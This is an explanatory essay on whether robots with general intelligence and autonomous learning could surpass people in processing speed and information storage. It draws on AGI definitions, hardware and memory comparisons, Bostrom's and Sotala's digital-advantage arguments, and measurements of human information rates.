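# Could robots surpass human intelligence in processing speed and information storage?

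## What does the claim say, and what do its terms mean?

A common claim in forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) is that robots could one day process knowledge faster than people and store more information. The claim applies only to robots that can learn by themselves and have general intelligence, which roughly means ordinary human ability across most kinds of mental work. A stronger version adds that robots might gain these two advantages while they still lag behind people in other respects.

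The claim is that if a robot had general intelligence and could learn autonomously, it could both process information faster than a person and store more of it. This leaves open whether or when anyone will build such a robot. Because the claim is only about what is possible, one such robot that turned out to be slow and store little would not refute it, but a proof that every such robot must be slow would. Supporters have to show that a robot could have both advantages together, not just that each is possible separately, because a system with a bigger store may take longer to find things in it. In *AI Meets Brain*, a survey of memory in brains and machines, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) count the delay from looking things up among the main bottlenecks of AI systems that keep their knowledge in outside databases.

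A robot is a computer-controlled machine with sensors and actuators (motors, grippers and other moving parts). A system without a body, such as a chatbot or a program that writes code, is a software agent. Much of the evidence on machine speed and memory comes from software agents and applies only partly to robots, which also have to move things.

### General intelligence and autonomous learning

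Researchers disagree about what general intelligence is. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They define "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks of human interest. For example, an ASI would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who worked on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and it would need perhaps a tenth of the time or less. Speed is part of their definition of ASI but not of AGI, so a machine could count as an AGI while being slower than a person at many tasks.

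The word "most" in the AGI definition matters for the point about order because it sets a lower standard than broad parity. A system reaches broad parity when it matches people in virtually all abilities, including its weakest one. If general intelligence meant broad parity, a generally intelligent robot could not gain any advantage before reaching parity.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, following a theory that psychologists derived from a century of human test results. Three of these are speed, long-term memory storage and long-term memory retrieval. A system with a full score would therefore have human-level speed and memory, and the claim would add only that it exceeds that level. The Google DeepMind definition avoids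 most of this overlap, so it gives a cleaner test. Both definitions cover only mental work. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills and touch, so a robot could meet their definition and still be poor at handling objects.

Some researchers object to using human intelligence as the yardstick. Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues (2021), in *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence*, define intelligence as the capacity to realize complex goals, and AGI as a non-biological capacity to do so autonomously and efficiently in a wide range of environments. Under these definitions, human intelligence is one of many possible forms of general intelligence. Their argument depends on distinguishing how difficult a task is for people from how complex it is. People find it harder to multiply two six-digit numbers than to recognize a friend in a photograph, even though the recognition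 takes far more computation. Evolution shaped the brain for perception and movement over an immense period, while abstract thought is a recent addition. Engineers work under the constraints of physics and technology instead, so a general machine would probably have different strengths and weaknesses from people. "Human level" might then be hard to define, because a machine that matched people in their best abilities would already far surpass them in others.

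Korteling and colleagues' paper predates today's language models, and its remark that AI systems struggle to interpret human language is out of date. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, full marks for reading and writing. The paper's argument about profiles does not depend on that remark. Hendrycks and colleagues defend human tests on the ground that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. These positions are compatible, because comparing robots with people requires human measurements, and Korteling and colleagues give a reason to expect uneven results from them.

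The other condition, autonomous learning, means acquiring and keeping new knowledge or skill from one's own experience, without people choosing the data or running the training. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, illustrate it with a toddler and a new toy. The child may try the toy at random, copy another child, follow a parent's instructions or imagine what the toy could do, and switches between these without help. They say learning in current AI is "outsourced" to experts who collect the data, design the training objective and build a new model when the old one no longer fits. A software agent that looks up a fact and loses it when the session ends has not learned it by the definition above. Researchers call the ability to keep learning over a long period without losing earlier knowledge or skills "continual learning".

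### Speed and storage

People who call a machine "fast" may mean its latency, its serial speed or its throughput. Latency is the time between an input and the response. Serial speed is how fast one running copy of a system completes steps that must follow one another. Throughput is the total work per second of all copies running in parallel.

If each step takes *s* seconds, *N* instances running at once complete *N*/*s* steps per second. A problem with *K* steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, still takes *K* × *s* seconds, however many instances are available. With a tenth of a second per step, a thousand instances complete 10,000 steps per second and could translate a thousand letters at once, but a proof with 600 dependent steps would still take a full minute. Genewein and colleagues call faster sequential computation "depth" and more parallel computation "breadth",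 and they list the speed of input and output separately from both.

Storage can also be divided into capacity, retrieval and updating. Capacity is the amount of information, measured in bits, that a system can keep and recover. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, and a memory with *W* reliably distinguishable states holds log₂ *W* bits. Retrieval is finding the right item, accurately and in time. Updating is adding new information, or correcting old information, without damaging the rest. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), a critique of how researchers score AGI, separates storage from retrieval because one system may store information but fail to find it later, while another may never store it.

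The scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 show how much these can differ. The model received 9 out of 10 for general knowledge and 4 out of 10 for retrieval, where it lost every point for not making things up. It received zero for long-term memory storage, which means their tests found no appreciable ability to retain new experience. Storage in this sense corresponds to updating, not capacity.

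### How a language model reads, writes and remembers

A language model is a neural network that continues a text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are on average a little shorter than an English word. The network converts the tokens into lists of numbers, passes these through many layers of arithmetic and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The network can process the tokens of an existing text at the same time, but it normally generates new tokens one by one because each depends on those before it. Serial speed therefore limits its writing more than its reading.

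Many models write out long reasoning before they answer. The computation a trained model spends this way is called test-time compute. It can improve the answer, but it also slows the response. Hendrycks and colleagues observed that GPT-5 often took a long time to respond in its "thinking" mode.

A model stores much of its knowledge in its parameters, the numbers set during training. Liang and colleagues describe several drawbacks of storing knowledge this way. The parameters stay fixed once training ends, so they contain no information about later events. They encode probabilities rather than exact records, so the model may produce false statements where it has little evidence. Further training is expensive and can erase earlier knowledge.

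The context window is the text or other input that a model can use at one time. Its contents disappear when the session ends unless a person or program saves them. Models also tend to overlook material in the middle of a long window, according to Liang and colleagues. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of memory in software agents, adds that the computation required grows with the square of the text's length, so twice the text requires about four times as much. On this view, a longer window enlarges a model's working memory but doesn't give it lasting storage.

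The remaining place to store information is outside the network, in files and databases. A program searches them and copies the relevant passages into the context window. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) contrasts knowledge in parameters with memory stored as visible text, which people or programs can edit piece by piece. Files can hold almost any amount of information, and correcting one entry doesn't change the others. Their weakness is that the search may be slow or return the wrong passage.

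The claim depends heavily on whether such files count as the system's own memory. If they do, any robot with a big enough disk stores more than a person. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that looking things up hides the lack of a lasting memory of experience and cannot replace one. Liang and colleagues view outside storage more favourably because it lets a system update its facts easily and trace where they came from. But people have notebooks and libraries too, so a fair comparison allows outside records to both sides or to neither. Genewein and colleagues faced a similar difficulty because better tools make people more capable, so they limited their imaginary experts to the technology of 2010.

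### How a model drives a robot

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. In *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics*, Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues (2025) include only systems that generate control commands directly, not those that choose from a set of predefined skills. At each step, the model receives camera frames, the instruction and often the robot's joint positions. It then outputs numbers such as joint velocities or a gripper command (*When Does Language Matter?*, 2026).

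Some of these models predict the next movement much as a language model predicts the next word, a method explained in *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). Engineers divide the range of each movement, such as forward and back, into 256 bins, which amounts to 8 bits per movement. In the model OpenVLA, these bins replace the 256 least-used tokens in a language model's vocabulary. Other models skip the conversion to tokens. The model π0 generates a whole chunk of movements in parallel, at rates of up to 50 per second, according to Kawaharazuka and colleagues.

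*FoveaVLA* (2026) describes how the robot can then carry out the first part of the chunk, look again and replan. A robot that works this way can have high throughput but also high latency. If it made 50 movements per second and carried out 25 before replanning, half a second would pass between looks. During that time, it would not respond to a cup that began to fall just after a look, however smooth its motion.

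More elaborate systems add a planning model. Infobae's *Gemini Robotics 2 permite el control inteligente de todo el cuerpo* (2026) reports that in Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, one model reasons about the steps of a task, talks with people and tracks progress, while a vision-language-action model moves the body. A smaller version runs on the robot. Google DeepMind has since announced a successor, which Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes as its most capable vision-language-action model. On-board computers are a constraint for the whole field. Kawaharazuka and colleagues identify latency and memory use as problems when large models run on robots with limited hardware. They also note that good training data often comes from people steering a robot by remote control, which is slow, expensive and the opposite of autonomous learning.

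### Three readings of the claim

Taken loosely, the claim has been true for decades, since pocket calculators beat people at arithmetic and hard disks beat them at record keeping. According to *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, on the website Writings by Ray Kurzweil, the first electronic computers did the work of thousands of clerks in the 1950s. But when programmed to reason, such machines only matched a human beginner in very narrow tasks, and when given robot eyes and arms, they took hours to find and grasp a few wooden blocks. If their speed at clerical work is enough to make the claim true, then the claim's two conditions, general intelligence and autonomous learning, add nothing to it, because these computers had neither.

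On a component reading, the claim means that a robot's parts are faster or larger than the corresponding parts of a person. Hardware specifications and measurements of the nervous system are relevant evidence. Effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms, is also relevant because better software can do the work of a bigger machine. This reading is the easiest to confirm, but the wooden blocks example shows that it can imply little.

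On a task reading, the claim means that a robot would finish whole pieces of work sooner than a person, or with more knowledge to draw on. The relevant evidence is timed trials in which people and machines do the same job to the same standard. The measured time has to include waiting, mistakes, checking and any physical movement the job involves. A specialized machine can pass such a trial for one task. A machine with general intelligence would pass for many tasks, and one that learned autonomously would also pass for tasks nobody had prepared it for.

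Under the whole-mind reading, which is the most ambitious, a robot would have a mind as general as a person's but would think faster and remember more. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a version of this claim, in which only hardware would limit how quickly a machine with human-level general intelligence could reason and plan. Nobody has demonstrated such a robot, so the evidence has to be indirect. Broad test batteries can show whether machines stay fast as their tasks become more varied, or whether the extra computation they do while working on an answer (test-time compute) uses up the speed gain. Long trials can show whether a machine's memory grows with experience without losing older material.

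Matching the full range of human abilities might use up a robot's speed advantage. Korteling and colleagues cite the roboticist Hans Moravec, who held that high-level reasoning takes little computation while perception and movement take an enormous amount. If he was right, a robot whose components are far faster than a brain's could still need most of them to see, balance and handle objects as well as a person does.

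## Why would a general digital system be faster and remember more than a person?

The case for expecting a robot to think faster and remember more than a person begins with its hardware. It has four premises:

1. The system runs on digital hardware.
2. Engineers can make such hardware faster, give it more memory and copy whatever runs on it, far enough to overtake a human brain.
3. The system keeps its abilities when they do this.
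4. Nothing else limits how fast it works or how much it remembers.

If all four hold, both advantages follow.

Premise 1 is true of nearly every robot today but might not stay true. Genewein and colleagues note that analog computation, which uses continuously varying signals instead of digits, could in principle need less energy.

The words "far enough" in premise 2 matter because a machine that started out slow enough could become a thousand times faster and still be slower than a person. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, imagines a computer just big enough to give a digital mind roughly the processing power and memory of a human brain, and counts only the hardware beyond that point as an advantage. Physics seems to allow computers far more powerful than that. Sotala cites an estimate that a one-kilogram computer made of ordinary matter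 could perform up to 10⁴⁰ operations per second, while his highest figure for simulating a brain in real time is 10²⁵.

The first human-level machine could be slow, though Vinge (1993) calls this far-fetched in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an early essay on superhuman machines. He expected the software to take so much trial and error that the hardware would be well ahead of the brain by the time the software worked.

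The claim's two conditions, general intelligence and autonomous learning, support different parts of this argument. General intelligence makes the extra speed useful across most kinds of mental work. A pocket calculator also satisfies the first three premises, but speeding it up would only make it calculate faster. Autonomous learning matters mainly for memory, because new storage starts empty. A system that relied on people to choose its data would add to its knowledge only as fast as they worked, however fast its processors were.

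Premise 4 is the weakest because a single unexpected bottleneck would make it false. Genewein and colleagues list several limits that would apply even to a superintelligence. Experiments on organisms, economies or the weather cannot be sped up unless a simulation can replace them, and moving or building things requires time and energy. The task reading of the claim depends on premise 4, but the component reading hardly needs it, because a chip's speed doesn't depend on whether it produces anything useful.

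Premise 3 is safer, though more so for some changes than for others. A copy of a program can do whatever the original could, and a faster computer can run the same program in less time. Extra memory helps only if the program can use it. In a robot, engineers may speed up the computer without speeding up the motors and cameras. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, considers an agent that runs faster while its surroundings stay the same. It receives less new information for each step of its thinking but has more time to reflect on what it receives. Hutter expects the agent to make better decisions as a result, though perhaps only up to a limit.

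### Lists of digital advantages

AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential list of the advantages of digital minds, from his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The first is faster components. Neurons fire at most about 200 times per second (200 Hz), while a modern processor runs at about 2 billion cycles per second (2 GHz), ten million times faster. The brain compensates by using many neurons at once, but anything it does in under a second can involve little more than a hundred sequential steps, and perhaps only a few dozen. Many useful algorithms are hard to run in parallel, so Bostrom thinks many cognitive tasks would be far more efficient if a mind combined fast sequential processing with the brain's ability to match patterns.

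Signals also travel much faster in machines. Axons, the fibres that connect neurons, carry signals at 120 metres per second or less. Optical links between processors can carry them at the speed of light, 300 million metres per second, which is 2.5 million times as fast. Faster signals allow a larger mind. If any two parts of a brain must exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds, the brain can be only about 60 centimetres across. An electronic system could meet the same requirement at the size of a dwarf planet. Computers can therefore have more parts as well as faster ones, whereas the skull and the body's energy supply help keep the human brain below 100 billion neurons.

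Bostrom writes that human working memory, which holds the information a person is using at the moment, has room for only four or five chunks. He warns that comparing this directly with a computer's RAM would be misleading, but he expects machines to have larger working memories. This might let them immediately grasp complicated relationships that people have to work through piece by piece. For long-term memory, he cites one estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits, roughly a hundredth of what a cheap smartphone held at the time. He adds that people take in information so slowly that they may never fill their memory.

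Machines also don't get tired. People tire after a few hours of work and their brains begin to decline after some decades, so a machine that thought no faster than a person could still do more work in a year. Software is also easy to copy, and copies might be able to share what they learn.

Sotala covers much of the same ground but says more about what a mind could do with better hardware. He discusses "digital minds", which include AGI and uploads, hypothetical copies of human minds that run on computers. A mind with twice the serial speed of a brain might have two seconds' worth of thoughts in each second. Even a mind that ran 10% faster would gain more than a month of extra thinking time over a year.

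Computers, however, have increasingly gained power by adding processors instead of by making each one faster. Sotala uses Amdahl's law to show why this may save little time. If a fraction *f* of a job can run in parallel, *n* processors finish the whole job faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

If 90% of a task can run in parallel, a thousand processors finish it only about 9.9 times faster than one, and no number of processors can make it more than 10 times faster. The additional power can still be used to solve a larger problem in the same time. Sotala suggests that a mind could use it to follow more trains of thought at once and consider more factors in a decision, somewhat like having a larger working memory. The brain is massively parallel, so at least some of the processes behind general intelligence must suit parallel hardware.

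John Danaher questioned parts of this survey in a commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He wondered why Sotala described speed in terms of how a mind perceives time, and concluded that Sotala presumably meant how quickly it performs mental operations, conscious or not. People perform unconscious operations much faster than conscious ones, so there is no single human speed for a machine to beat. Danaher also doubted that every operation involved in intelligence can run in parallel.

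How fast a digital mind runs on a given computer depends on the mind's design. Sotala reports estimates of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ operations per second for an upload that runs in real time, but one estimate for a mind with a more efficient design is only 10¹⁴. On a computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second, the efficient mind would run 10,000 times faster than a person if the work could spread across all the processors. An upload that needed 10²⁵ would run ten million times slower than a person on the same computer.

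Danaher's broadest question was whether these advantages are the right kind to support arguments that AI will rapidly improve itself or overpower humanity. He thought supporters of those arguments would need to explain more fully how the advantages would lead to those outcomes. The claim about speed and storage is narrower, because a machine could surpass people in both without being able to design a better machine or defeat anyone.

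Twelve years after Bostrom's book, Genewein and colleagues made their own list of six advantages, which concern whole systems more than parts. These are the speed of input and output, the speed of internal processing, working memory and memorization, the ability to move between computers, exact copying, and the sharing of experience. Genewein and colleagues note that existing models have already memorized large parts of the internet. Copying preserves what a system has learned as well as its program, so its owners could back it up, pause it and restart it. All six advantages grow with more computing power. People benefit from better computers too, but they expect AI systems to benefit disproportionately, so the gap should widen.

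### From fast parts to fast thought

A machine whose parts switch ten million times faster than neurons will not necessarily think ten million times faster, because its speed also depends on how many parts it has and how much each of them has to do.

The speed of a digital mind depends on at least three quantities. If each processor performs *R* operations per second, *P* processors work at once and each step of output takes *C* operations, then the system can produce at most

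*R* × *P* / *C*

steps per second. A high switching rate raises *R*, but *C* can be enormous. Suppose a language model has 10 billion parameters and uses each of them once per token, in one multiplication and one addition. It then needs 20 billion operations for every token. A single processor that performed 2 billion operations per second would take 10 seconds to produce one token, which is far slower than ordinary speech. Such models are usable only because real AI chips perform a great many operations at the same time. Even this formula is generous, since it leaves out the time that chips spend fetching parameters from memory, and a network's layers have to run one after another.

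The same reasoning explains how a brain with slow parts can be powerful. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, cites an estimate that fully simulating the human brain would take more than an exaflop, or 10¹⁸ operations per second, and puts a desktop computer at about 10 gigaflops, or 10¹⁰. By these figures, the brain does a hundred million times as much computing as the desktop, although its parts are ten million times slower. Bostrom also acknowledged in 2014 that the brain's total computing power still compared favourably with that of digital computers, though the best supercomputers had come within the range of plausible estimates for the brain.

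Lawrence's comparison probably overstates the brain's power relative to computers. Hutter gives a lower estimate for the brain, 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, and specialized AI chips are far more powerful than the desktop in Lawrence's example. Simulating a brain may also take much more computation than doing the same mental work another way, just as simulating every atom in a pocket calculator would take vastly more computation than the sums it performs. The size of the gap is therefore very uncertain, and the ratio of switching rates does not reduce that uncertainty.

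*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, offers a more careful version of the argument from components. According to the article, transistors can switch billions of times per second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. Even if a transistor had to switch a thousand times in a row to do the work of one neural spike, a digital brain running at a billion switches per second could get through a million spikes in sequence each second, compared with a neuron's hundred. It would therefore think 10,000 times faster than a person.

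This avoids the crudest form of the fallacy because it allows for many operations per spike. It also counts only the operations that must follow one another, which is the right way to estimate serial speed. But it assumes that everything else can happen in parallel, on circuits built for the purpose. If each neuron needed hundreds of transistors to represent its state, a whole brain would need tens of trillions of them, plus the circuitry to determine when each neuron should fire. *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges that scientists have not agreed on how much circuitry that would take. It presents the figure as a point about what is physically possible, and the argument is reasonable on those terms, but it doesn't show how fast any machine that engineers know how to build would think.

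The argument starts from a simple design with fixed wiring, which *If Anyone Builds It* notes could not learn. The later estimate also depends on building as much of the circuitry as possible into the hardware. A robot that learns autonomously has to keep changing its connections, so it could use the fastest version of this design only if its circuits were adjustable, which might make it slower.

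According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Bostrom argues that an AGI might think up to a million times faster than a person and so do more than a thousand years of mental work in a day. That is a hundred times the figure in *If Anyone Builds It*, which suggests that these estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. Better evidence comes from how fast people and existing models take in and produce information.

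### Speed and quality

Even a mind that ran 10,000 times faster than a person might not be more intelligent. *Superintelligence 5*, a post from a reading group on Bostrom's book, summarizes his distinction between speed, collective and quality superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, only faster. The outside world would seem very slow to it, and it might cope partly by living in a virtual world or in a very small body. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together and is especially good at jobs that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, but it need not be faster than people at what they can already do.

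These forms suit different tasks. In the post's example, one person who worked ten times faster would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately might find it only a little sooner than one. Bostrom thinks any of the three forms could eventually lead to the others, for example if a fast mind used its extra time to design a better one. Each form could therefore indirectly do whatever the others can.

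A robot that surpassed people in processing speed and information storage would be a speed superintelligence with a large memory. It wouldn't have to be qualitatively smarter than a person, but many people who think such robots are possible assume that a faster mind with more memory would also be smarter. Vinge questioned this assumption in 1993. He called a human-like mind running at high speed "weakly superhuman", and thought that most speculation about superintelligence dealt only with this weak kind. He then imagined speeding up a dog's mind and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He allowed that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

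In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Walsh argues that a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess. He says human intelligence depends on many things besides speed, including years of experience and training, and a higher clock speed may not replace them. Hutter similarly points out that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, and that dogs are more intelligent than worms for reasons other than speed.

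In reply, *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) points out that almost any system performs better with a faster processor or more memory. It adds that most intelligence tests have time limits, so a faster test-taker would score higher. This second point is weak because a time limit only affects people who could solve a problem with more time. A dog would score zero on a written test however long it had. Still, the reply does show that speed and intelligence overlap in practice, because people who measure intelligence usually count some speed as part of it.

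Speed matters in search, which means trying out possible actions or explanations and keeping the best. Vinge points out that natural selection tests variations in living animals, whereas people can imagine what would happen and reject a bad idea without acting on it. He estimates that this lets people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Doing a similar kind of search much faster made an enormous practical difference, although it took a new kind of mind to do it.

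Many AI programs, which Hutter calls anytime algorithms, produce better answers when they have more time. A faster computer lets such a program consider more possibilities in one second, so the answer it gives after that second may be better. This makes it hard to clearly separate speed from intelligence. More memory can help too, by letting a system store the results of earlier searches or weigh more facts together.

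In chess, extra speed helps a program much more if it can judge which moves are worth considering. If a player has about 30 legal moves at each turn, looking *d* turns ahead means checking about 30*ᵈ* sequences of moves. Running this exhaustive search ten million times faster adds only log 10⁷ / log 30 turns, or fewer than five. If the program could reliably narrow each choice to three promising moves, the same increase in speed would let it look nearly 15 turns further ahead. More speed wouldn't help a dog play chess, because a dog doesn't know what a legal move is and so has nothing to search.

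Genewein and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AI in general. They say that brute-force search fails in virtually every realistic field, including chess, even though more computing power should in theory allow more search and therefore more intelligence. Progress has come largely from searching more efficiently, with better assumptions about where good answers lie. They also find that extra test-time compute helps current models only to a limited extent before their performance levels off.

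How much a faster mind gains also depends on the task. In noughts and crosses, an example Hutter uses, a player who has learned the best strategy cannot play better by thinking faster. In simple, well-defined planning problems, some algorithms would find the best answer if they had unlimited computing power. But many algorithms for realistic learning problems stop improving before they reach the best answer, even with more computation. A robot that had learned very little about its surroundings might also stop improving too soon, because more thinking can't fully make up for missing information.

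The animal objection therefore shows that speed alone doesn't create intelligence. It is much weaker against a robot that already has general intelligence, since such a robot would start with roughly human concepts and ways of reasoning. Extra speed and memory would let it apply them to more possibilities. It would probably be better than a person at problems where the answer is easy to recognize but takes a long search to find, but it might have no advantage on problems that require a new idea.

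### Lawrence's argument from communication

Lawrence gives a different reason to doubt that a fast machine would think as well as a person. He suggests that human intelligence owes much of its character to how little people can communicate. They can say or read only about 60 bits per second, he estimates, whereas a computer can send and receive gigabits. He compares minds by their "embodiment factor", which is computing power divided by communication bandwidth. In round numbers, the calculation is

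human: 10¹⁸ operations per second / 10² bits per second = 10¹⁶

computer: 10¹⁰ operations per second / 10⁹ bits per second = 10

A person performs about ten thousand trillion operations for every bit they communicate, while a computer performs about ten. Lawrence compares the human mind to a Formula 1 engine in a car with tyres as narrow as a bicycle's, because the mind has immense processing power but can communicate very little of what it processes.

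People therefore have to choose carefully what to say. They also can't share one detailed picture of the world, so each person has to build their own, including a model of other people and what they know. Lawrence illustrates this with a scene that a playwright described to him. A woman's mother has been seriously ill. Her partner comes home, finds her sitting silently on the sofa and goes to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle boil, she bursts into tears because she realizes that he knows what has happened. They understand each other without speaking because each already has a detailed model of the other's mind.

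Genewein and colleagues discuss a later version of this argument that applies it to AI. In that version, the narrow channel forces people to form deep models of the world and a hierarchy of abstractions, simplified concepts that each stand for many particular cases. A machine that can exchange huge amounts of raw data has less need for such concepts, so it might never develop the ability to form them, or might form quite different ones. If so, the high bandwidth that helps make machines fast could also make them less likely to have general intelligence.

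Genewein and colleagues answer that training on human data seems to produce models that can, to some degree, understand human abstractions and reason with them. A language model gets many of its concepts from text, in which people have already compressed their experience into words. This is a good answer for existing concepts, but Genewein and colleagues say it is unclear whether such training is enough to overcome the problem.

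Lawrence's human figure is uncertain because it relies on an estimate of the computation needed to simulate a brain. With Hutter's lower estimate of the brain's power, the embodiment factor falls to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴, still vastly higher than the computer's 10. The computer's figure is more doubtful, because it measures what the hardware could send, while a language model communicates by choosing one token at a time. If it chooses from 100,000 tokens, each choice carries at most about 17 bits. The model with 10 billion parameters would then perform more than a billion operations per bit of output. That is much closer to the human figure than Lawrence's 10, though still far below it. The comparison is less favourable for input, since a model can read text far faster than it writes.

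A related worry is that AI systems may be able to use human concepts but not invent new ones, a hypothesis Genewein and colleagues call the "abstraction barrier". They imagine training a modern model on as much text as today's models use, but with no scientific knowledge from Newton's time or later. They think the model would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, since it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation and calculus. The experiment would be hard to run because there isn't enough text from before Newton. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether current models can go beyond the ideas in their training data or are superhuman only in speed and memory.

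Robots based on general digital systems could surpass people in speed and memory yet still depend on people for fundamentally new concepts. They might get around this limit by using their sensors and actuators to form concepts from direct experience and test them by experiment, which a model trained only on text cannot do. Genewein and colleagues caution that the physical world would limit the speed of such tests, since a chemical reaction takes the same time however fast the robot thinks.

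## How fast do people and machines take in and produce information?

Lawrence estimated that people can say or read only about 60 bits per second. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) reviewed laboratory experiments, typing studies and world records spanning most of a century, and concluded that people act, perceive and memorize at about 10 bits per second. They estimate that the sense organs gather about a billion bits per second, a hundred million times as much.

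### Counting bits in behaviour

To measure the information in someone's behaviour, Zheng and Meister ask how many different things the person might do in the next second and how likely each one is. If action *i* has probability *pᵢ*, the uncertainty about what the person will do, called the entropy, is

*H*(*A*) = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*.

Some of this uncertainty is noise, such as typing errors. The information rate is therefore *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A*|*C*), where *H*(*A*|*C*) is the uncertainty that remains for an observer who knows the task and everything the person has done so far. If a typist copies a manuscript perfectly, an observer who has the manuscript can predict every keystroke, so *H*(*A*|*C*) is zero.

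Their main example is an expert typist who copies a handwritten text at 120 words per minute, or 2 words per second. They count 5 characters per word and 1 bit per character:

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

A keystroke carries little information if a reader could have guessed it. If a typist made 10 keystrokes per second on a 32-key keyboard and was equally likely to press any key, each keystroke would carry log₂ 32 = 5 bits, for a total of 50 bits per second. The rate for English is lower because readers can often guess the next letter. Typists rely on this predictability too, and they slow down sharply when copying random characters. How hard they strike each key doesn't count because it doesn't change the text.

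Few people type this fast. The New York Times (2024) reports that 168,000 volunteers in a Finnish study averaged 51 words per minute, or about 4 bits per second by the same method.

To check whether finger speed is the bottleneck, Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate perception from movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and then solves it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. A record holder inspected his cube for about 5.5 seconds before solving it, so he took in 11.8 bits per second. In another contest, a memory champion studied a shuffled deck of cards for 12.74 seconds and recalled the order after a delay. A deck can be in about 2²²⁶ orders, so he took in nearly 18 bits per second.

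| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Choosing which key to press when a light flashes | about 5 |
| Typing English (expert) | 10 |
| Moving the hand quickly between targets | 10–12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorizing a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 |
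| Recognizing an object, over half a second | 30–50 |

These estimates from Zheng and Meister's survey differ by a factor of ten, so 10 bits per second is a rough figure rather than a constant. Some of the higher estimates are probably too high. Zheng and Meister acknowledge that their figure for speech includes much of the redundancy in language, which they removed from the figure for typing. At 1 bit per character, someone speaking at 160 words per minute, the recommended pace for a presentation, produces only 13 bits per second.

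Their figure for reading also looks high. It assumes that the eyes take in 7 to 9 letters every 200 to 250 milliseconds, or 336 to 540 words per minute. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite 238 words per minute for non-fiction, or about 20 bits per second. Zheng and Meister themselves describe 700 words per minute as triple the normal rate, which implies a normal rate of about 233, close to the slower speed.

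Other measurements are lower than 10 bits per second. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) estimated a limit of 3 to 4 bits per second for cognitive control, the processes that select which information reaches the conscious mind. They varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how long people saw it, then calculated the limit from the accuracy of people's responses. A few bits to a few tens of bits per second seems a safe range for deliberate human behaviour.

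### A billion bits in, ten bits out

The sensory figure comes mainly from the eye. One cone, a light-sensitive cell used for colour vision, can transmit about 270 bits per second, and an eye has about 6 million of them:

270 bits/s × 6 million ≈ 1.6 billion bits/s.

Much less information reaches the brain than the receptors can transmit. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye. Zheng and Meister estimate that strong stimulation can make each fibre fire 50 times per second, and that each spike carries about 2 bits, which gives at most 100 million bits per second. Xie and Alanwar report a lower estimate of about 10 million, which other researchers obtained by recording from guinea pig cells and scaling up to a human eye. The ratio of input to behaviour is therefore a hundred million using what the receptors can transmit, but between one million and ten million using what one eye sends to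 the brain.

Machines discard most of their input too. Zheng and Meister give the example of AlexNet, an image-recognition network that sorted pictures into 1,000 categories, reducing an image of 1.2 million bits to a label of about 10 bits. A camera's data rate is therefore a poor measure of how quickly a robot uses what it sees.

The gap in people exists partly because the senses work in parallel, while deliberate thought seems to handle one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another, although a player who could examine them all at once would have a great advantage. Meister told Scientific American that the gap would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel at 10 bits per second each, and called their inability to do so "a deep mystery".

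The rate of output is also a poor measure of how much thinking someone does, because it measures how fast they choose actions and leaves out the computation behind each choice. A chess player who thinks for 20 minutes before choosing between 32 equally likely moves produces only 5 bits, or about 0.004 bits per second.

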